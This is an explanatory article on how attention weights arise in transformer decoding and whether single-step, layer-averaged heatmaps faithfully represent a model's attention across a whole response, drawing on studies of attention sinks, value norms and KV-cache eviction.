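# Validity of attention-based interpretability across decoding steps and layers

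## How attention weights arise while a model writes

Attention-based interpretability is the practice of explaining a language model's behaviour by its attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly the model, at each position in a text, draws on the positions before it. For example, if a chatbot stops following an instruction halfway through an answer, a researcher may measure how much weight the instruction received and offer a low figure as the explanation. The method is attractive because the weights come directly from the model's computation. They are also never negative, and each set adds up to 1, so they look like shares of a budget.

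A model computes billions of attention weights while writing one long answer, but published figures often show only a single row of coloured words. To produce that row, researchers tend to take the weights from one next-token prediction and average them over the model's layers and heads. Judging whether the row represents the rest of the weights requires some knowledge of how they arise.

### From a sentence to a row of weights

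A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and suppose that a model continues it with "the city of Paris." Counting one token per word and one for the full stop, the prompt fills positions 1 to 5 and the response positions 6 to 10. (Real models often split words and put a marker at the start of the text, which changes the counting and nothing else here.)

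Almost every current language model is based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, it keeps a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights, and each head adds its result to the residual stream. The decoder of the 2017 model had 6 layers with 8 heads each; models today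 have many more.

Inside one head, three learned matrices turn the residual stream at position *i* into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \qquad (j \le i)$$

Here *d* is the length of the key vector, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because long vectors tend to give large products, which they suspected made training harder. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. In an invented example, the query at "is" scores 1, 2, 0, 3 and 0, after division by the square root, against "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is" itself. The weights are then about 0.08, 0.23,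 0.03, 0.62 and 0.03. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so "France" gets 2.7 times the weight of "capital" despite scoring only one point more.

The head then adds up the values in those proportions, $\sum_j a_{i,j} v_j$, and an output matrix writes the result into the residual stream at position *i*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over, so a large weight need not mean a large influence. The vectors also change from layer to layer. By a late layer, the stream at "is" (position 5) may already contain much information from "France", so a weight on that position applies to the mixture.

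The sum in the formula stops at *i* because of the causal mask, which keeps a position from using tokens to its right. Software usually implements the mask by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In a table with one row per query position, a head's weights fill a lower triangle. The row for "The" has a single entry, which is always 1, and the row for "is" has five entries.

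### One new row per token

All five prompt tokens are available from the start, so the model can process them in parallel, in a pass called prefill. Every head in every layer computes five queries, five keys, five values and its triangle of attention weights. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position, "is", into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, in this case "the", which completes the first decoding step.

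From here on, the model adds one position at a time. It takes in "the" at position 6 and computes a query, a key and a value for that position alone. It has kept the keys and values of positions 1 to 5 in the KV cache, so it can use them with the new query without recomputing them. Each head produces one new row of six attention weights. The model then predicts "city", takes that in at position 7, and continues until it predicts the end-of-text marker.

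| Decoding step | Query position | Token there | Weights in the row | Token predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | is | 5 | the |
| 2 | 6 | the | 6 | city |
| 3 | 7 | city | 7 | of |
| 4 | 8 | of | 8 | Paris |
| 5 | 9 | Paris | 9 | . |
| 6 | 10 | . | 10 | end of text |

The cache works because the rows that the model has already computed never change. For example, the vector for "France", at position 4, enters the first layer depending only on the token and its position. The mask lets row 4 use only keys 1 to 4, so the attention output there depends only on the first four tokens, and the feed-forward part adds nothing from other positions. The second layer therefore starts from vectors that depend on nothing to their right, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Adding "the" at position 6, or a thousand tokens after it, leaves row 4 unchanged in every head. Hugging Face's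 *Caching*, a manual page for the Transformers software library, gives the same reason for storing keys and values.

This lets researchers recover the attention weights from every generation step in a single parallel pass. After the model writes its answer, they join prompt and answer into one text and run the model over all ten tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. The term comes from training. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains that the model there predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own guesses. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes its use in evaluation, with one forward pass over a question and a fixed answer. Row 8 of the pass is the same row that the model computed at step 4 of live generation, because both use the same eight tokens.

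Replaying a response through the model reproduces the attention weights from generation only if the model generated that exact sequence of tokens. If a researcher replays a reference answer written by a person, the weights instead show how the model attends when reading text it did not write.

Turning off the KV cache can change the text a model generates. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, had three open models solve school mathematics problems with and without the cache. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they add numbers in a different order, which leads to different rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. The generated texts differed in every case, even when the model always took its most probable token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the token differences disappeared. An answer regenerated without the cache to collect attention weights may therefore differ from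 the original. Saving the original tokens and feeding exactly those back in avoids this problem. Small rounding differences in the weights will remain, though I would not expect them to matter in a heatmap.

### Which row belongs to which word

Labelling the table's rows by their tokens can mislead readers, because the model predicts the token at position *n* from the query at position *n* − 1. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines its measurements this way and uses the row of the last prompt token for the first generated token. In the example, the attention used to predict "Paris" is in the row labelled "of", while the row labelled "Paris" holds the attention used to predict the full stop.

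A generated token therefore has no effect on attention until it becomes the next query. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), whose *AggTruth* method detects hallucinations from attention, point out that the weights returned with a new token would be the same whichever token the model had picked. If random sampling had produced "a" instead of "the" at step 1, row 5 would be identical, and the first difference would appear in row 6. Row 5 can therefore help explain the probabilities of "a" and "the", but not why sampling picked one over the other.

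Matys and colleagues hypothesised that the row from step *t* + 1 describes token *t* better than the row from step *t*, because only the later row reflects the token itself. Using the later row is reasonable for a detector that labels words already written, but the earlier row is the relevant one for explaining why the model wrote a word. If a study doesn't specify which row it uses, readers may match each token with the wrong row.

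According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the library's generation function can return one entry per generated token, each with a block of attention weights for every layer. With the cache on, the first entry covers the whole prompt, so in the example it holds a 5 × 5 table per head, and the second holds a single row of six weights. Only the last row of that first table is the attention for step 1. Averaging the whole table would wrongly include the other four rows, whose queries did not predict any token the model wrote.

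### The full measurement

All this fits in one array with four indices. For a prompt of *P* tokens, let

$$A[t, \ell, h, j] = a^{(\ell,h)}_{P+t-1,\; j}$$

be the weight that head *h* of layer *ℓ* gives to position *j* at decoding step *t*. Fixing the step, layer and head leaves one row, which sums to 1. Matys and colleagues work with an array of this kind, restricted to the positions of a passage that the model is supposed to rely on. Their list of models gives Llama-3.1-8B, a common test subject, 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. For such a model the six steps of the example produce 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights.

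A published heatmap is a slice of this array, an average over part of it, or both. The familiar picture of a prompt with its words shaded fixes *t* = 1 and averages over layers and heads:

$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A[1, \ell, h, j]$$

where *L* is the number of layers and *H* the number of heads in each. In the example it keeps five numbers out of 46,080. They belong to the prediction of "the", three steps before the model predicts "Paris".

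Other studies summarize the array differently. Matys and colleagues sum over the passage to get an attention share for every head at every step, then average the shares over windows of eight generated tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the heads separate but averages each head's token-by-token table into a sentence-by-sentence one. It covers 20 reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before an answer, with a mean length of 4,208 tokens in about 144 sentences. At those lengths, a typical cell averages about 850 pairs of tokens. The resulting table covers the whole trace, whereas the shaded prompt covers one step, but it doesn't show which word in a sentence received the weight.

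Some models use sliding-window attention, in which a query can attend only to a fixed number of recent positions, so not every array reaches back to the first token. Matys and colleagues limited their texts to 4,096 tokens for this reason.

### Why studies so often read one step

Part of the reason is habit. Bogdan and colleagues observe that interpretability methods have often focused on a single forward pass. The last prompt position is the natural place to look in such a pass, because prefill computes its attention row before the model has written anything.

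The full array of attention weights is also large. A text of 2,000 tokens, run through a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, gives 32 × 32 × 2,000 × 2,000 weights if every position counts as a query. That is about 4.1 billion values, or 8.2 GB at two bytes each. Nearly half of them are zeros above the diagonal, which ordinary software still stores. The row for one step takes about 4 MB across all the heads. The full array grows with the square of the text's length, so reasoning traces need much more memory. The model that Bogdan and colleagues used has 48 layers of 40 heads, and its array would take about 68 GB at 4,208 tokens.

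Fast attention software does not keep the weights. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, found that standard attention spends much of its time writing the square table of weights to the graphics processor's main memory and reading it back. Their program processes the keys in blocks. For each block, it updates a running maximum of the scores and a running sum of their exponentials, adds the block's contribution to the output, and discards the scores. The output is exact, but the program never writes the table of weights to main memory. On a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time for a forward and backward pass from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

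Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, report that programs of this type are now the default in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used systems for serving models. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B with inputs of 16,000 tokens, recomputing the weights raised the average delay between tokens by 22.7%, while a modified program that exports only the weights above a threshold raised it by 4.9%. Exporting only these weights is suited to finding strong individual links, and it keeps the output small because a row sums to 1, so at most 100 of its weights can exceed 0.01. However, it can miss much of the attention that a group of tokens receives. If each token in a 500-token system prompt receives a weight of 0.001, the prompt holds half of the row's weight, but a threshold of 0.01 would record none of it.

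Reading attention at every step is more practical than these figures suggest, because a researcher can summarise each row and then discard it. Storing one attention share per head per step for 2,000 steps takes about 2 million values, or 4 MB, the same as a single complete row. In Lan and colleagues' tests, again on Llama-3.1-8B, generating summaries used an average peak of 16,088 MB of memory. Their own method, which scores the prompt tokens at every step from that step's row, used 17,998 MB and slowed generation from 7.46 to 5.69 tokens per second. Attention rollout, which multiplies whole attention matrices through the layers, used 42,649 MB on the texts it managed to finish.

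A claim based on one averaged row may not hold across steps or layers. Even with the same layers and heads, the row at the chosen step may differ too much from the rows at later steps for the conclusion to cover the whole response. Combining the 1,024 heads differently at that same step, or selecting different ones, might also change the conclusion.

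## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

Suppose that a head gives "France" a weight of 0.6 in the row that the model uses to predict "Paris". The weight shows where the head reads from, but how much it takes also depends on the value vector at that position, which may be nearly zero. Even a large contribution may have little effect on the output if later layers don't use it, or if other heads write the same information and the model would still predict "Paris" without this head.

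People usually look at a heatmap to learn why the model produced its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to a human reader. Shading "France" is a plausible explanation of "Paris" even if the attention head had no effect on the output, so the fact that a heatmap looks sensible is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

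### The dispute of 2019

The argument over whether attention weights are faithful began with an older kind of text classifier, in which a recurrent network processed a text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a label, such as "positive" for a film review. Researchers often shaded the words by attention weight to explain the label.

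Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which estimate how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed slightly. The other used the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, it averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it averaged only about 0.1 for both. They conceded that irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But noise alone would not explain why agreement with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately.

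"Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely moved the prediction. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01, and the difference it found was often close to the largest the measure allows. In one negative review, the largest original weight was on "waste" and the largest alternative weight was on "was", but the model gave the same score for both sets of weights. Hospital summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words settle the diagnosis.

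Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In models that attended over sentences, zeroing the largest weight changed the label but zeroing a random one did not for 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset. For 84% to 90%, neither changed it. They also removed items one after another, ranked by attention or by gradient, until the label changed. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

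In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that they accepted the comparison of rankings but not the experiments with substitute weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had built a separate set by hand for each example. A film review in their data has 179 words on average, and the classifier reduces all those weights to one number, so it is unsurprising that other weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

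Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the test cases were poor. On news topics, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights, so learned attention contributed almost nothing to performance. For a fairer attack, they trained whole adversarial models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the differences in weights were less extreme. They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that saw every word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights therefore held information about which words matter. Even so, a second model could reach the same predictions with different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that this should make anyone looking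 for the one faithful explanation cautious.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that whether a large attention weight means a large influence depends on the task. When a model classifies a single text, its attention layer acts as a gate that scales each word up or down, and the model can work without it. When a model compares two texts or translates one, the weights also depend on something other than the words they apply to, and the model needs them. The table shows the paper's results for recurrent models. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for translation, which is scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

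| Task | Learned weights | Change with equal weights in training and use | Change after shuffling in use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −7.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

The contrast is large, although a loss of 7.8 points on Yelp is not negligible. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled weights in transformers, and performance fell substantially even on single texts. This shows that a transformer needs its attention, but not that the largest weights mark the tokens responsible for a particular output.

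### What carries over to decoder models

The 2019 finding that scrambling attention weights often leaves the prediction unchanged does not carry over to the decoder models behind today's chatbots. It held for recurrent classifiers because their recurrent layers had already moved information between words, which only attention does in a decoder. The label-flip test doesn't transfer easily either. Serrano and Smith warned that language modelling has so many possible outputs that almost any change might flip the top one, so a test needs a finer measure of change.

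The problem of alternative weights carries over, and long prompts make it worse. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) cites an earlier result that a head's weights are not unique when the text has more tokens than the head's vectors have entries. With 1,000 tokens and value vectors of 64 entries, the head's output gives 64 equations, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds another. That leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights could change without altering the head's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, since the model's queries and keys produce only one of these sets of weights. But the rest of the model receives only the head's output, which would be the same for any of them.

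In two recent studies of language models, average attention weights did not predict behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 if the model failed and 0.012 if it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text across 36 matched cases. Only one kind affected behaviour, and it was not the one that received the most attention. Both studies averaged over heads, and the second measured only one layer, so the weights of a few individual heads might still have predicted behaviour.

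### How much a head takes from a position

A head multiplies each value by its weight before adding them up, so the length of the value matters as much as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product. In the notation used above, with $W_O$ for the head's output matrix, position *j* contributes the vector $a_{i,j}\, v_j W_O$ to position *i*. Its length, or norm, is

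$$\lVert a_{i,j}\, v_j W_O \rVert = a_{i,j}\, \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "France" a weight of 0.1. If the transformed value has norm 0.05 at the first token and 2 at "France", their contributions have norms 0.045 and 0.2. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token nine times as dark, even though "France" contributes more than four times as much.

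Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, without a causal mask. BERT's heads often put large weights on [SEP], a marker that separates passages. Its value vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the marker contributed little. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. More common words also had shorter vectors, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight. In a German–English translation model, the products of weight and vector length matched human word alignments better than the weights alone did.

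Researchers can compute these products for a decoder with little extra computation, because the KV cache already holds the values. But the norm ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long one may point in a direction that no later layer uses. The product therefore measures the size of a position's contribution to a head's output, not how much the model's output depends on that position.

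### Attention sinks

Tokens that receive large weights but contribute little are common, and are called attention sinks. A sink is often the first token, and it receives much of the weight from many positions regardless of its meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens. *Attention Drift* (Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), which studies small models that draft text for larger ones, reports that the sink is the first token in the Llama models it examined and the second in Qwen models.

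Sinks can badly distort an attention share. Suppose the first token of a 500-token system prompt is a sink with a weight of 0.70, and the other 499 tokens receive 0.05 in total. The prompt's share is 0.75 with the sink and 0.05 without it. If 0.20 of the weight later moves from the sink to recent tokens, the share including the sink falls to 0.55. A reader might conclude that the model has begun to use its instructions less, although the other 499 tokens still receive 0.05.

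The usual explanation begins with the softmax. Because a head's weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with a near-zero value is a harmless place. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turned this into a bound. Let a sink receive at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, let the head's output have norm at most $\delta$, and let no value be longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens can then contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so they can cancel only that much of the sink's contribution. It follows that

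$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink's weight is 0.9, the output's length is at most 0.02, and no value vector is longer than 2, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.24.

Besides empty sinks, Fesser and colleagues describe a second kind that collects information and broadcasts it to many positions. The attention pattern looks the same, but the sink's value has ordinary length. They found both kinds in a large image model, where the values of the empty sinks were less than a fifth as long as usual. Setting those values to zero made little difference, but blocking attention to the empty sinks disrupted the model. Blocking presumably forces the head to read from other positions, so an empty sink can still matter by letting the head add almost nothing to the output. These results come from image models and small artificial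 tasks, and the balance between the two kinds may differ in language models.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama and Qwen models turn an ordinary token into a sink. One or two early blocks, each an attention or feed-forward part of a layer, add very large numbers to a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. Later layers rescale every vector before using it, and after rescaling, these tokens' vectors are almost the same in any text, so other positions can reliably attend to them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* adds that in Llama-2-7B the first token's vector grows suddenly at the same layer where attention to it jumps, and treats the growth as the trigger.

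Despite that timing, sinks can exist without huge numbers. When Sun and colleagues changed the rescaling step, the huge numbers disappeared but the sinks remained. They attribute the sinks mainly to the size of the attention heads and the lengths of text used in training. They could also remove the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also kept the sinks while suppressing most of the huge numbers, which it explains as a response to pressure that sinks create during training. On this evidence, huge numbers are one way sinks can form, but the softmax account better explains why models have sinks.

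Some recent models have an explicit way for a head to do nothing. Eldenk and colleagues describe two designs. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The weights still sum to 1, but a weight of 0.6 behind a gate of 0.1 has a tenth of its usual effect. GPT-oss, an open model family from OpenAI, adds a learned number $b$ for each head to the softmax. Writing $s_{i,j}$ for the score that the query at *i* gives the key at *j*, after division by the square root, the weights become

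$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m} \exp(s_{i,m})}$$

The weights on actual tokens now sum to less than 1. In the earlier example, where "France" scored 3 and received 0.62, setting $b = 2$ would lower that weight to 0.51 and the sum of all five weights to 0.81. Eldenk and colleagues saw no sink in GPT-oss. Attention shares from such a model are not directly comparable with those from Llama, because one token's share can fall without any other token's share rising.

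### What a position still holds in a deep layer

Deep layers operate on mixtures of tokens, so even a large contribution from the position labelled "France" may not come from the word itself. To measure this difference in BERT, Pascual and colleagues used 1,800 short texts and computed gradients from each head's output back to both the vectors entering that layer and the original word vectors.

The attention weights correlated strongly with the contributions of the incoming vectors, above 0.85 in 90% of heads. Their correlation with the contributions of the original words was much weaker. After four layers it was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. The weights were therefore an accurate guide to which positions a head read from, but in the later layers they indicated little about which words the information came from.

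Pascual and colleagues concluded that BERT stores general context at the [SEP] marker and that heads retrieve it from there, whereas the norms reported by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that heads take almost nothing from [SEP]. The two results are compatible because Pascual and colleagues scaled each head's contributions to sum to 1. Their measure therefore shows each word's share of the total contribution, but not how large that total is.

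A causal mask limits the mixing in a decoder. The first position can contain only the first token, and "France" in the example can absorb only "The capital of". Later positions can absorb more, so the answer may draw on the prompt through intermediate tokens, a process known as relay. The answer can then depend heavily on the prompt even when the attention weight on the prompt is low.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, describe a failed attempt to read relations between words from attention. They report that by the middle layers, the similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had "dropped substantially". They also report that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions or added noise. This would be a serious warning about judging heatmaps by eye, but they give no effect sizes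 for either attention test. The figures in their paper concern separate experiments on word embeddings. A drop in similarity also does not prove that the word is gone, since the model may have moved it to another part of the vector. Pascual and colleagues cite earlier work that could still match BERT's deep vectors to their input tokens, despite heavy mixing. "Loss of token identity" is best understood as dilution. The word can often still be recovered, but an attention weight on its position also covers much other information.

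### Explaining why a head attends where it does

If a position holds a mixture, it helps to know which part of the mixture attracted the head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this at the AI company Anthropic. They first train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the residual stream into features, which are directions that researchers can often label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If feature *f* has strength $x_{i,f}$ at position *i* and direction $u_f$, the stream there is roughly $\sum_f x_{i,f} u_f$. A head's score depends on a product of the streams at two positions, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

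$$s_{i,j} \approx \sum_f \sum_g x_{i,f}\; x_{j,g}\; (u_f^\top W u_g)$$

Here $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the full version adds terms for constants and for what the features don't capture. The largest terms show which feature at the query position matched which feature at the key position. A second calculation estimates how much each head contributed to a link between two features. It multiplies the attention weight by the strengths of both features and by how well the head converts one into the other, so the weight is only one factor.

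In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then another that broke off at "Aunt", and predicted "Sally". The weights show that certain heads attended to the first "Sally", but not why they did. The decomposition traced the attention partly to the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on that token. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common aunts' names instead. To get this result, they had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, and they suspect that later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending. If so, a head can have a large weight and a real function even though removing it changes little.

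In another example, Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit and pushes the model towards "Yes", and another that does so when they clash and pushes it towards "No". When the researchers replaced the yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from one group to the other and the answer flipped. An average over both groups could show the same weight on "banana" for either answer, which is one reason the choice and weighting of heads matter.

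The method explains the score at each position, but a position's weight also depends on the scores at other positions. If "capital" had scored 5 instead of 2 in the earlier example, the weight on "France" would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.12, even though its own score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, along with the features that reduce attention to it, but they still have to search for the important features by hand.

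## Whether attention at one step represents attention at later steps

Even a faithful account of what every head attends to at step 1 explains only the first generated token, which in the example is "the". When the model later predicts "Paris", each head has a new query, and nothing in the attention formula requires it to match the same keys as the query at step 1.

The attention row for step 1 covers only the prompt, so it cannot show whether the model later draws on a plan from its own second sentence. Researchers can still measure whether later queries, when they attend to the prompt, favour the same prompt tokens as the step 1 query did.

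### Deleting prompt tokens as a test

Much of the evidence comes from attempts to save memory. *Moment-KV* (Jana, Nishad and Singh, 2026) reports that the KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes 128 KB per token, or nearly 13 GB for 100,000 tokens. Many programs therefore delete the keys and values of tokens that look unimportant, a practice called eviction.

Some of these programs choose which prompt tokens to keep before the model has written anything, using only attention within the prompt, usually from its last few dozen positions. The choice is good only if later queries need the same tokens. A reader who takes a one-step heatmap to represent a whole response makes the same assumption. Researchers can test it by keeping the full cache and comparing early attention with later attention, or by deleting the low-ranked tokens and checking whether the answers get worse.

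*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that attention at one step represents attention at later steps. The researchers used conversations with prompts of more than 3,000 tokens and responses of more than 512. They divided each prompt into 128-token windows and, for each of the last 20, averaged the attention weights to find which prompt positions received the most attention. The positions that received the most from the last window were highly similar to those that received the most during generation. The researchers then split the response into four 128-token windows and compared each with the last prompt window. The overlap, plotted layer by layer, stayed high in all four. They concluded that the important prompt tokens "remain unchanged during generation".

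The same paper shows that the important positions in a document depend on the instruction. When Li and colleagues gave Mistral-7B different instructions about the same text, the model attended most to different parts of it. The method still identified the important positions when the instruction came before the document instead of after it. Attention near the end of a prompt therefore seems to reflect the task, which helps explain why it predicts later attention.

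However, both sides of the comparison are averages over 128 queries, so windows can overlap heavily even when single rows differ greatly. A prompt token that receives a weight of 0.5 at one step and nothing at the other 127 averages 0.004. It would rank below a token with a steady 0.005, even if the most important word in the answer depended on it.

### From the last prompt token to the first generated one

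In *DeferKV*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared single queries with later attention in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They tested each model on four tasks: summarising government reports, summarising news articles, summarising meetings and completing code. Each pairing of model and task had 30 examples, for a total of 360. The models wrote their full responses with nothing deleted from the cache, and the researchers then examined the queries of the last 32 prompt tokens and the first 8 generated tokens.

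They looked only at attention to the part of the prompt before those last 32 tokens, and rescaled each query's weights on that part to sum to 1. Let $p$ be the rescaled weights of the query under test, and $a^{(t)}$ those of the query at the *t*-th generated token. For a response of *T* tokens, the reference was the average from the ninth generated token onwards:

$$o = \frac{1}{T-8} \sum_{t=9}^{T} a^{(t)}$$

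To compare the weights, Wang, Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their midpoint, $m = (p+o)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,o) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j o_j \log_2 \frac{o_j}{m_j}$$

Their similarity score is 1 − JSD, which equals 1 for identical distributions and 0 if no token has weight in both. They also computed a recall score, which is the fraction of the 512 prompt tokens with the largest weights in the reference that are also among the 512 largest for the query under test. It ignores differences in weight within each set of 512. They calculated both scores for each head, then averaged over heads, layers and examples.

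Agreement rose more when the query moved from the last prompt token to the first generated token than between any other neighbouring positions. This move raised similarity by 0.056 and recall by 0.052, or about 27 of the 512 tokens. Between neighbouring generated tokens, similarity rose by an average of 0.009 and recall by 0.007. From the first generated token to the eighth, these rises add up to about 0.06 and 0.05, so attention continued to approach its later pattern, but more slowly.

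The paper's "first decode query" belongs to the first generated token, so its attention row is used at step 2. The row used at step 1, which most one-step heatmaps show, belongs to the last prompt token. On this evidence, the row researchers usually read represents the rest of the response less well than the next row does. A likely reason is that a chat prompt usually ends with a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, while the next query belongs to a word of the response.

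The paper gives the absolute levels only in a chart and describes the agreement of the prompt queries as moderate. The jump therefore shows that the next row is a better guide, but not how good a guide either row is. Recall also has to be compared with chance, because picking 512 tokens at random gives an expected recall of 0.26 from 2,000 tokens but only 0.05 from 10,000.

The extra row also improved the models' answers after eviction. Wang, Li and colleagues limited Qwen3-8B's cache to 128 prompt tokens per layer and tested the model on LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks. It averaged 44.38 when they used only prompt queries to select which tokens to keep, and 46.12 when they also used the first generated token's query. With the full cache it scored 49.77, so the extra row closed about a third of the gap. Waiting for three more generated tokens raised the score on long government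 reports only from 27.06 to 27.21, with a larger budget of 1,024 tokens per layer.

The similarity score has two limitations as evidence about a heatmap. First, rescaling removes any change in the total weight on the prompt. Weights of 0.4 and 0.1 on two prompt tokens become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, and so do weights of 0.04 and 0.01. The score would therefore miss the fall in the prompt's share that often occurs as a response grows. Second, attention sinks can inflate the score. If two rows each put 0.7 of their weight on the same sink and have no other token in common, their similarity is 0.70, although the overlap is of no interest to a reader.

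### What an average over steps hides

A single row can resemble the average of later rows without resembling any one of them. For example, a head might alternate between two tokens, with weights (1, 0) at odd steps and (0, 1) at even steps. Each row has a similarity of 0.69 to the average, (0.5, 0.5), but 0 to the rows on either side. A study that used the average as its reference would report fair agreement for this head, even though its attention changes completely at every step.

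The effect weakens when the head rotates among more tokens. With ten tokens, each row's similarity to the average is 0.24. Comparing every pair of rows and plotting their similarity against the number of steps between them would avoid the problem. It would also distinguish a head that alternates from one that drifts slowly in one direction.

Qin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CAKE*, measured the movement itself. For each token, they took the variance of its attention weight across query positions, and then added up the variances:

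$$V = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}_i(a_{i,j})$$

The alternating head has a variance of 0.25 for each token, so its *V* is 0.5. A head that always gave both tokens 0.5 would have the same average but a *V* of 0. On texts from LongBench, *V* differed greatly across layers, models and texts. Attention stayed on the same tokens in some layers and shifted between tokens in others.

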